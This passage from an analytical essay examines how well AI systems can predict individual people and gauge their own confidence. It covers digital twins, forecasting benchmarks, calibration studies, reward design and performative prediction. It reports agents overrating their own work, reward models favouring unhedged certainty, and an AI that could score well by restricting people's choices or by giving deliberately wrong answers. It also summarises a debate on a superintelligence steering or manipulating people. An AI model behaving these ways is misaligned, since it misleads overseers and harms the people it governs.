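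The survey missed other facts that were already true by age nine. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents let her use their address to get into a better school. Lola's grades averaged 3.75, while the model had predicted 3.04. Sometimes the survey asked about the right thing too crudely. Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. The model predicted that her grades would average 2.71, and they averaged 1.25.

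Learning error arises because the model has too few children to learn from, in this case 2,121. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the list to 1,000 variables and allows only two to interact at a time. The model would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate.

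The effect of collecting more data therefore depends on whether that means more families or more variables. More families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because each combination of values would become rarer. A survey that asked about neighbours might have explained Lola's grades, but it would also have added a variable whose effect the model could misestimate for everyone else.

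This error, like irreducible uncertainty in general, is irreducible only relative to the available data. Those data include the outcome itself, and *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that measuring the outcome better can make it more predictable, just as better predictors can. Charles's grades in one bad term, for example, were a poor measure of how he did at school, and an average over several years would probably have been closer to the prediction.

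### Digital twins

Language models may offer a way around the shortage of cases, because developers have already trained them on an enormous amount of text about how people think and behave. A digital twin is a language model used to predict one person's further answers from their past ones.

Early results looked strong. Park and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Because people don't always answer consistently, the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how well the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the twins scored 83% on a general social survey (86% when they also had survey answers), compared with 74% for a model that knew only demographics. The twins scored 80% on personality questions and 66% on economic games. Toubia and colleagues then built twins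 of 2,058 Americans from their Twin-2K-500 dataset, which contains more than 500 survey answers per person. These twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. This implies that the participants were only about 82% consistent, so some of a twin's errors come from the person's own inconsistency.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. They ran 19 new preregistered studies on subjects such as privacy, misinformation and hiring algorithms. The original participants and their twins answered the same questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare. The researchers also tested models that were given less information about each person.

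| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. A program can score well on this measure without knowing anything about the people it predicts. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, a program that always answers 4 has an accuracy of 0.71, and it does better still if answers cluster near the middle. A model with no personal information scored 0.734, so the twins' score of 0.748 doesn't mean that they know three quarters of what there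 is to know about a person.

The correlation measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers, which is closer to what an agency needs to know when it decides whom to investigate or help. A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an R² of about 0.04 even after the best linear rescaling, about the same as for the four worst-predicted outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

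One measure can also improve while the other stays the same. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model given only demographics might predict 3 for both, while a full twin might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point per person, so they are equally accurate, but only the full twin ranks the two people correctly.

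Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. Most people agree with certain survey statements and most disagree with certain others, so a model that predicts the most popular answer for everyone can do well on Park's measure. Peng and colleagues also note that Park's data aren't public and that outsiders can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

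The twins' answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the person each twin represented. The twins' answers also reflected factual knowledge that the person lacked. The twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, whom benefit agencies often deal with.

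### Whether newer models know people better

Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for this test. They also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but none did better overall. The highest correlation they reached with any set-up was 0.232, using GPT-4.1.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared how well older and newer models predict how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. This task should suit the models, and the models had each person's party affiliation. The average correlation with individuals' answers rose from 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 for GPT-5.4. It rose from 0.017 to 0.111 between two Llama models and fell slightly, from 0.195 to 0.187, between two Qwen models. All three newer models came closer than the older ones to the average human result. These comparisons involve few models and one subject,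 but they suggest that models can improve much more at predicting averages than at predicting individuals.

The same researchers also re-examined 12 experiments from the original Twin-2K-500 data. In the framing experiment, the wording of a problem shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. Among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The twins therefore reproduced the average effect of the wording fairly well but gave almost no information about who would answer higher or lower than the rest. The median correlation across all 12 experiments was 0.028, counting the one experiment in which the twins' answers never varied as zero.

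Two other tests found similar limits. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models the earlier answers of a Dutch survey panel and tested them on the same people's answers from 2023 onward. The earlier answers brought the models closer to the overall spread of human answers, especially on stable attributes and values, but individual predictions remained weak. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models a person's social-media posts and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The posts didn't consistently help, and the models did best on people near the middle of each trait. This study used older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so it is weak evidence about the newest ones.

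The best result of 2026 came from Germany, where Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best set-ups reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation across people of 0.590, or an R² of about 0.35. The twins improved as they received more of each person's answers, though the gains shrank towards the end.

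Much of the difference from Peng's result probably comes from the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested the twins on questions held back from the same household survey that supplied the twins' information, and someone's answers about their job and health help a good deal in predicting their income and satisfaction. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Lundberg and colleagues likewise expect prediction to work better when a past value of the same outcome is available or when the forecast covers a very short time, such as a day. A governing AI could therefore be quite good at filling gaps in a person's file and still be poor at predicting what that person will do after a sanction or a bereavement.

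### Averages and public events

Predicting how many people will do something is easier than predicting which people will. Suppose that 1,000 defendants each have a 30% chance of missing court, independently of each other. Nobody can say with confidence whether a particular defendant will appear, but in 95% of cases between about 270 and 330 will miss court. An agency can plan its courtrooms around that range without knowing who will be absent. The range is no longer reliable when something affects everyone at once, such as a transport strike on the day of the hearings, because individual deviations from the average no longer cancel out.

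AI systems have also become much better at forecasting public events. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park found that GPT-4 did not significantly beat a forecast of 50% on every question, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has been the main benchmark since then. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as conflicts and share prices. The answers don't exist when the models respond, so they can't have been in the training data.

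In ForecastBench's early results, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The general public scored about 0.121, and leading models scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they couldn't. Earlier in 2026, superforecasters still led by 0.017. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated that lead to about a year of progress and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. By July, the institute thought some already had, and its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described the results as more consistent with a tie than with a lead for the models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the systems at this level are usually ordinary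 frontier models inside a program that guides them through a long research process.

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the tie. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares this year's models with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026, which should help to settle this. Good Judgment also points out, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that entrants can submit the market's current price as their own forecast on market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 human and machine forecasters and found that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none had beaten the price they were given by more than chance would explain. The superforecasters hadn't either, so the result counts against the market questions as a test more than against the machines.

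*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional human forecasters scored higher than bots in four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although the gap in one contest could have been luck. The professionals still led every individual bot on the FutureEval leaderboard. The current evidence suggests that AI systems are at or near the level of top human forecasters on short yes-or-no questions about public events, but it does not show that they are clearly better.

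This kind of forecasting skill doesn't transfer easily to individuals. An election forecaster can use polls, news reports, past elections and often a market price. Forecasts about one person usually lack such sources. No newspaper reported Charles's move to the basement, for example. A government could reasonably trust an AI's forecast of next year's unemployment rate and still have no reason to trust the same system to predict whether one claimant will find work.

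### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek made a general argument about this kind of private fact in a critique of central economic planning. He argued that no planner ever has all the information needed to calculate the best use of resources, because it exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the minds of millions of people. Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine that stands idle on Thursdays or a worker who is better at one job than another. Statistics can't give a planner this knowledge, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in ways that matter locally. Hayek's solution was to let the people with the knowledge make the decisions and let prices coordinate them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without anyone having to tell them why.

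Knowledge about Lola's neighbour is of this kind, and Hennessey's "not very close" is a small example of the statistician's problem. The argument applies to a governing AI even if the AI doesn't manage an economy, because an agency's forecast of how a family will cope also depends on facts that the family knows and the agency doesn't.

One reply is that Hayek described a limit of the technology of his time. In the 1960s, the economist Oskar Lange argued that electronic computers could do the calculation for which planners had once needed a market. The modern form of the reply also addresses knowledge, which concerned Hayek more than calculation did. Phones, payments and sensors now record local circumstances as they happen, and language models can read what people write in their own words, so an agency no longer has to fit Hennessey's home life into four boxes. Park's results give this some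 support, since adding a two-hour interview raised the normalised accuracy from 74% to 83%.

The reply to Hayek's argument works for facts that people could state but nobody had asked about. It works less well where information is plentiful but irrelevant, and Lundberg and colleagues warn that companies' and governments' digital and administrative records may be less useful for prediction than survey answers. It doesn't work for knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Bella's mother could not have told an interviewer how she would react to her husband's death, because she didn't know. People may also stop telling the truth once they learn that an agency acts on their answers, so a system with authority could end up with worse data than a researcher without it.

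### Chaos and steering

Even complete records might not be enough. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argue that physics limits what any intelligence can predict, however powerful it is. Their argument rests on chaos, the property of some systems that small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε and it grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is about

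ε × e^(λt)

The time until the error reaches some unacceptable size Δ is therefore (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε). Because of the logarithm, better measurement has rapidly diminishing returns. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days, and gaining ten more days requires another thousandfold improvement in precision. Heninger and Johnson point out that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Quantum physics rules out perfect measurement, so no amount of intelligence removes the limit.

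Whether this applies to people is much less certain. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson say that nobody has established which is true of the brain as a whole. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, people would be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, because it couldn't always foresee how they would respond to what it said. Heninger and Johnson also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact path isn't, just as a climate is more predictable than the weather on one day, but not when the statistics themselves shift unpredictably.

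Commenters on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong argued that prediction is the wrong test of power. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after twenty bounces, so they keep it in parts of the table where they can control the next shot. A superintelligence could similarly choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable. One commenter argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer because a tiny push at the right moment has large effects. Others pointed out that people manipulate each other all the time without being able to predict each other precisely.

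Steering also has limits. It works only while the controller keeps watching and correcting, because a chaotic system soon drifts off course when left alone. One commenter suggested that if an AI's influence over a person needs constant upkeep, a stay in the countryside might be enough to end it. People can also resist, and can base their choices on something random that the AI can't predict.

I think the reply succeeds as an argument about power but makes the problem of uncertainty worse. A governing AI can make its forecasts more accurate by learning more about people or by restricting what they can do. Prison staff can predict where inmates will be at midnight better than any model in the Fragile Families Challenge could predict an eviction, even without understanding the inmates' characters. So if designers reward a system only for accurate forecasts and also give it authority over people,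 it can score well by restricting them. Its high confidence would then be justified, but only because people had fewer choices.

### Limits that greater capability could remove

Learning error is the limit that a more capable system is most likely to reduce. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that any expert can yet pick out the few variables that matter in a life, but their argument doesn't rule out an AI that could. How much this would improve predictions is unknown, because they didn't measure how much of the error in predicting grades was learning error rather than irreducible error. The agreement among the 160 teams doesn't show this either, because all the teams used data on the same 2,121 children.

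Missing and crude measurements are a different kind of limit, because the predictor lacks access to the information. A superintelligence with the original survey would have seen the same "not very close" as everyone else. It could design better questions and learn more from the answers, but someone would still have to ask Hennessey, and she would have to be willing to reply. A government could remove much of this limit with today's technology by watching people more closely, but whether it should be allowed to is a moral question as well as a technical one.

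Events that happen after the forecast are even harder to predict. A system can update its forecast as news arrives, but that helps only with decisions that can wait. For a decision made when a child is nine, a more capable system might identify some risks that would otherwise have been surprises. If Bella's father had an undiagnosed illness, a better forecaster with his medical records might have noticed it, but if he died in a road accident, it could have assigned him little more than the ordinary risk of one.

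## Whether AI systems know when they are likely to be wrong

Because there is so much about a person that a forecaster can't know, a governing AI needs a way to tell its stronger forecasts from its weaker ones. Here, a system knows when it is likely to be wrong if its confidence in its answers is well calibrated and tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A fraud model built on past files outputs a probability directly, but a language model outputs text, so someone first has to get a probability from the model.

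### Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "yes" a probability of 80% when it answers a yes-or-no question, a program can take 80% as its confidence. This works badly for models that reason at length first, because they have usually committed to an answer by the time they write it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that token probabilities were much too high for this reason.

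Another method is to ask the system the same question many times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. If 14 of 20 answers agree, the confidence is 70%. This can reveal an unstable answer but, like an ensemble, it can't detect a mistake that is repeated consistently.

The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. The model generates that percentage as text, so patterns in its training data can affect the answer. For example, people write round numbers more often than other numbers, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) predicts that models' answers will reflect such patterns as well as the models' real uncertainty.

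*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares what different methods of estimating a model's confidence require. Most commercial services don't expose token probabilities. Repeated sampling is slow and expensive for an agent that takes dozens of steps. Training a separate program to estimate confidence from a model's internal states requires access to those states and labelled examples. An agency that rents a closed model can therefore do little except ask the model how confident it is.

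An agent may report low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, and only an unclear request is a reason to go back to the person who made it. Matsnev had agents report these two kinds of doubt separately on a set of tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. On a benchmark of simulated household chores, a score that penalizes both missed and needless questions was 73% higher than with one earlier method and 36% higher than with another. A benefit agency could similarly separate doubt about what a claimant will do from doubt about what the claimant wants.

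### Why training can inflate confidence

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know", so it should always guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes this argument about most current benchmarks. A penalty for mistakes would change the incentive. If a wrong answer cost three points, a guess with probability p of being right would pay only when

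p − 3(1 − p) > 0

which means only when p is above 75%. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential evaluations and found just one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, "I don't know" can score lower than an answer with small fabrications in it.

Training can create the same incentive. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model towards outputs that earn a reward, and for reasoning models the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess then earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake earns the same as an admission of ignorance. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident. Damani and colleagues measured the effect using the expected calibration error,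 which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, calculated over groups of answers with similar stated confidence. On subjects outside the training data, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Human raters also inflate the confidence that models express. Developers often show people pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict which answer they will prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one such reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Similarly, the human raters showed no preference for emphatic certainty but were biased against hedging. So it seems a model can satisfy raters by leaving out expressions of doubt.

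*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that models' stated confidence moved towards the top of the scale after this kind of training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that a bias towards confident answers persists in newer reward models. All those tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. A correction to the reward models reduced the bias in all of them.

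*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a 2023 finding that training models on human preferences made their token probabilities less well calibrated but their stated percentages better calibrated. Inflated confidence therefore seems common but not inevitable, and it depends on which measure of confidence a developer uses.

### One hundred software tasks

An agent working through a long task has to judge more than a single answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict their own success on 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A typical solution changed 107 lines of code across four files, and it counted as a success if it passed hidden tests.

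The researchers used three models, with one copy of each doing the work and another estimating the chance that the first would succeed. Before the work began, the estimating copy could read the existing code but not run it. During the work, it saw everything done up to the 25%, 50% and 75% points. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished solution. In a further test, the researchers told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

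| Model | Before | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After | After a bug search | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

After the work, all three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

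Seeing the finished solution didn't help. On the discrimination scale, where 0.5 is guessing, GPT scored 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it, Claude 0.64 and 0.55, and Gemini 0.53 and 0.51. None of these differences is statistically significant by itself, but all three scores fell. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible solution, but the solution failed.

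The midway fall in confidence, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet", gave little indication of whether a task would succeed. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, and it fell about as much in tasks that succeeded as in those that failed. Claude's fell slightly more in the successes, by 46 points compared with 38. Gemini is a partial exception, since its ability to distinguish successes from failures rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the tasks progressed, though it had only 22 successes. An agency that called in a person whenever an agent's confidence dropped would mostly be reacting to how far the task had progressed.

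### Bug searches and recalibration

The instruction to look for bugs lowered the estimates for all three models. In one task, a one-line change failed. The ordinary reviewer had thought it sensible and given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs had found that a later step would still leave out the new information, and had given it 25%.

When most tasks fail, subtracting the same amount from every estimate improves calibration but doesn't help predict which ones will fail. The bug search lowered GPT's estimates almost as much on successful tasks (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points), so the estimates distinguished between the two no better than before.

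Simple recalibration could therefore reduce calibration error more than the bug search does. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the stated probabilities to the observed results. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it cut the error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug search only cut it to 0.30. But recalibration doesn't make a model better at telling which tasks it got right, so GPT's corrected estimates would be close to 35% for nearly every task.

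The bug search seems to have found real faults for Gemini and Claude. It lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8 points respectively. The sample is small, so these differences could be due to chance. The search also raised the cost from 23 to 52 cents a task, which would be cheap for a decision about somebody's benefits if the improvement held up.

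Agreement between models was a poor sign that they were right. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After the instruction to look for problems, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. An agency that consulted models from three companies could therefore get the same wrong answer from all of them.

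### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Several later studies report smaller gaps. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success on computer tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, a large model, was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The other two, small enough to run on a consumer device, were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. All three lowered their predictions for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

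GLM-5.2's 13-point gap is much smaller than the 35 to 77 points that Kaddour and colleagues found before work began, but its tasks were easier for it. It succeeded 73% of the time on the first benchmark, so it couldn't have been overconfident by more than 27 points. Gemini succeeded only 22% of the time, so it could have been overconfident by up to 78. The average can also mislead. On one task in Suvarna's study, GLM-5.2 and a small model both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the small model in none.

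*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a paper mainly about whether agents can manage their time, covers the most recent models with published self-assessments. In preliminary experiments, agents rebuilt computer programs from scratch and then scored their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points and often gave it about 80 regardless of the result. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and on several runs gave it a score in the mid-90s when the real score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10 points.

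Opus 5's tendency to underrate its own work could be a sign of progress, but it passed 96.8% of the tests on average, which left little room to overrate itself. It gave itself 86 on two runs where it scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On a much harder program, Opus 5 and Sol each gave themselves about 70, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. A model that always gave itself a score in the 70s or 80s, however well it did, would produce the same pattern.

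The time forecasts in the same experiments show that a model can appear to know how long it will take when it is making about the same guess for most tasks. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, and neither model's forecasts varied much with how long a task took. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close.

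An agent can be well calibrated at each step of a long task and still misjudge its chance of getting the whole task right. Suppose it correctly reports a 95% chance of getting each of ten steps right. Its chance of getting all ten right is about 60% if the errors are independent, 95% if they always occur together, and 50% if they never do. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured this dependence between errors in runs of up to 50 steps by four models. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict the outcome better than the number of steps taken so far. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

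The evidence since February is therefore mixed. In some newer tests, models' stated confidence is closer to their actual results, and one leading model now underestimates its results, but none of these studies repeated Kaddour's experiment on newer models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also collected their self-scores before adding GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to their tests. There is even less evidence that models have become better at predicting which particular pieces of work will fail.

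### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If the usual reward encourages guessing, developers can change it. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer along with a confidence q, and rewarded it with

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second part is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

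p² − (q − p)²

As with any proper scoring rule, the model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under the usual reward, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, whatever the stated confidence. Under the new one, it earns an average of 0.01 if the stated confidence is 10% and −0.80 if it is 100%.

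Both parts of the formula are necessary. If developers rewarded calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The same problem would return if they replaced the Brier score with the logarithmic score. An answer honestly given with 50% confidence would then score an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0. The logarithmic score's heavy penalty for false certainty is useful when an agency chooses between forecasters, but in training it can encourage a model to give wrong answers deliberately.

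Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about short passages, some of which lacked the facts needed to answer. The calibration error was 0.37 with the usual reward and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy hardly changed (63.0% and 62.1%). Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, about half the untrained model's 0.40, but stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

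Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied the idea to agents doing simulated household tasks. At every step, the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and training afterward scored each estimate against the final result. The agent attempted each task six times in each round of training.

The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent still succeeded about 20% of the time. Much of that fall came from the agent learning how rarely its steps belonged to successful attempts. Only about 6% did, because failed attempts ran longer, and its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent also got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Of the early steps where it was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training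 and between 56% and 66% afterwards.

Hathidara then separated two skills that an overall score combines: recognising that a task is one the agent usually fails, and recognising that the current attempt is going worse than its other attempts at the same task. Training mostly improved the first skill. The trained agent was better at ranking tasks by how likely it was to fail them, even at its first step, before it had seen any result of its actions. It was no better than before training at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, except in the opening steps of some text-adventure games.

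One reason is that when all six attempts at a task fail, training moves every statement about that task towards "this will fail", and the data contain nothing to distinguish a better attempt from a worse one. A governing AI trained this way might learn that cases involving housing debt tend to go badly, but it wouldn't learn from this that it had misread a particular tenant's file.

### From software tests to decisions about people

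Coding tasks are only indirect evidence about forecasts of people. The agents in these experiments estimated whether their own work would pass a test, while a governing AI has to estimate what other people have done or will do. A model could be bad at one and decent at the other. GPT's 38-point overconfidence in Kaddour's experiment would add at least 0.14 to a Brier score. That is more than the total score of leading models in ForecastBench's early results, so those models can't have been that overconfident about public events. The coding results bear more directly on clerical government work, where an agent gathers records, applies a rule and reports that it has processed the file correctly.

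The remedies depend on knowing the outcomes. Software tests produce results within minutes, and Hathidara's live training used 120 rounds, each of which needed the results of its own attempts. An agency that predicted foster care placements within two years would need 240 years to run that many rounds if it waited for the outcomes of each. It could instead train on old files all at once, but each file records only one course of action, taken under the policy at the time. The agency can't handle the same family's case six times from the same starting point to find out which attempt was a mistake.

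Kaddour and colleagues warn that calibration becomes hard even to define when success is a matter of judgement, as it would be for a decision to take a child into care. Damani's reward also trains a model's confidence to match the recorded labels, even when those labels are wrong. If the benefit agency that recorded every flagged claimant as a fraudster used this reward to train a model on its records, the model would learn to give each flagged claimant a 100% chance of being a fraudster. Measured against those records, its calibration error would be zero, although only 25% of those claimants had committed fraud.

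Other outcomes are never observed. *Narrow Decision Models* recommends reinforcement learning for cases where a system sees only the result of the action it took. For example, sending a message to one department shows whether that department was the right one, but not which other department would have been. Detention provides even less feedback, because when a court holds a defendant on a model's prediction of a new offence, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed it.

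How much an agency can do about this depends on what it predicts. A careful investigator can often establish whether someone has committed fraud. If the benefit agency thoroughly investigated 1,000 flagged claimants chosen at random, it would find about 250 frauds, give or take 27, which is enough to replace the 100% with a nearly accurate figure. But no investigation can establish what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court could learn how often such predictions come true only by releasing some of the people it would otherwise have held.

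## How forecasts change what they forecast

Detention hides whether a forecast was right, while other responses leave the outcome visible but change it. If caseworkers visit every family with a high forecast of eviction, fewer of those families lose their homes, and the agency can't tell from the results alone whether the forecasts were too high or the visits worked. A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts, directly or through the decisions it informs. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because saying it is the act of apologising.

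As Perdomo recounts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who read a forecast may act in ways that make it false. One of his examples was Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. If Moriarty expects Holmes to take the train all the way to Dover, Holmes should get off earlier. But if Moriarty expects that too, Holmes should stay on, and each further prediction gives Holmes a reason to change his plan again.

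### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Herbert Simon, writing about elections, proved in 1954 that a public forecast can influence an outcome and still be right. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved the same in a separate paper that year. The proofs use fixed-point theorems from topology, but the idea is simple when the forecast is a single probability. Let g(p) be the probability that the event happens after the forecaster publishes p. At p = 0, g(p) can't be lower than p, and at p = 1 it can't be higher. So if g has no jumps, g(p) must equal p for some p from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who publishes that p will be right.

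Suppose a housing agency forecasts whether families will fall behind on rent, and gives more help to families with higher forecasts. After it publishes p, the probability that a family falls behind is

g(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the agency forecasts that no families will fall behind, it gives no help, and 80% of them do. If it publishes 80% instead, it gives enough help to cut the rate to 32%. If it then publishes 32%, it withdraws much of that help and the rate rises to 61%. When the agency forecasts a rate of p, the actual rate is 0.8 − 0.6p, so the only forecast that comes true is 50%.

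An agency that keeps publishing the last rate it observed will approach the forecast that matches its own outcome, 50%, without having to calculate it. Its forecasts run 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% and so on, because each error is 60% as large as the one before and in the opposite direction. If the outcome changed by more than the forecast did, the errors would grow instead.

The 1954 proofs showed that a self-consistent forecast exists but not how to find one, and whether one exists depends on the setting. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

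Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, it may not be the best one for the people concerned. When the housing agency publishes 50%, half of the families fall behind. If it told everyone 100%, the forecast would be badly wrong, but only 20% would fall behind. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe this as a tension between forecasting outcomes and steering them. Their example is the early-warning systems that American school districts use to find pupils who may not graduate. If a district helps those pupils graduate, the original forecasts look inaccurate.

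Recalibrating a tool can then undo the benefit of acting on its forecasts. Suppose a school helps every pupil whose forecast risk of dropping out is at least 50%, and its help halves the risk. Of 100 pupils with an 80% forecast, 40 drop out instead of 80. A statistician who compares the forecasts with the results finds them 40 points too high and lowers the forecast for such pupils to 40%. The next 100 such pupils no longer qualify for help, so 80 of them drop out.

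### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

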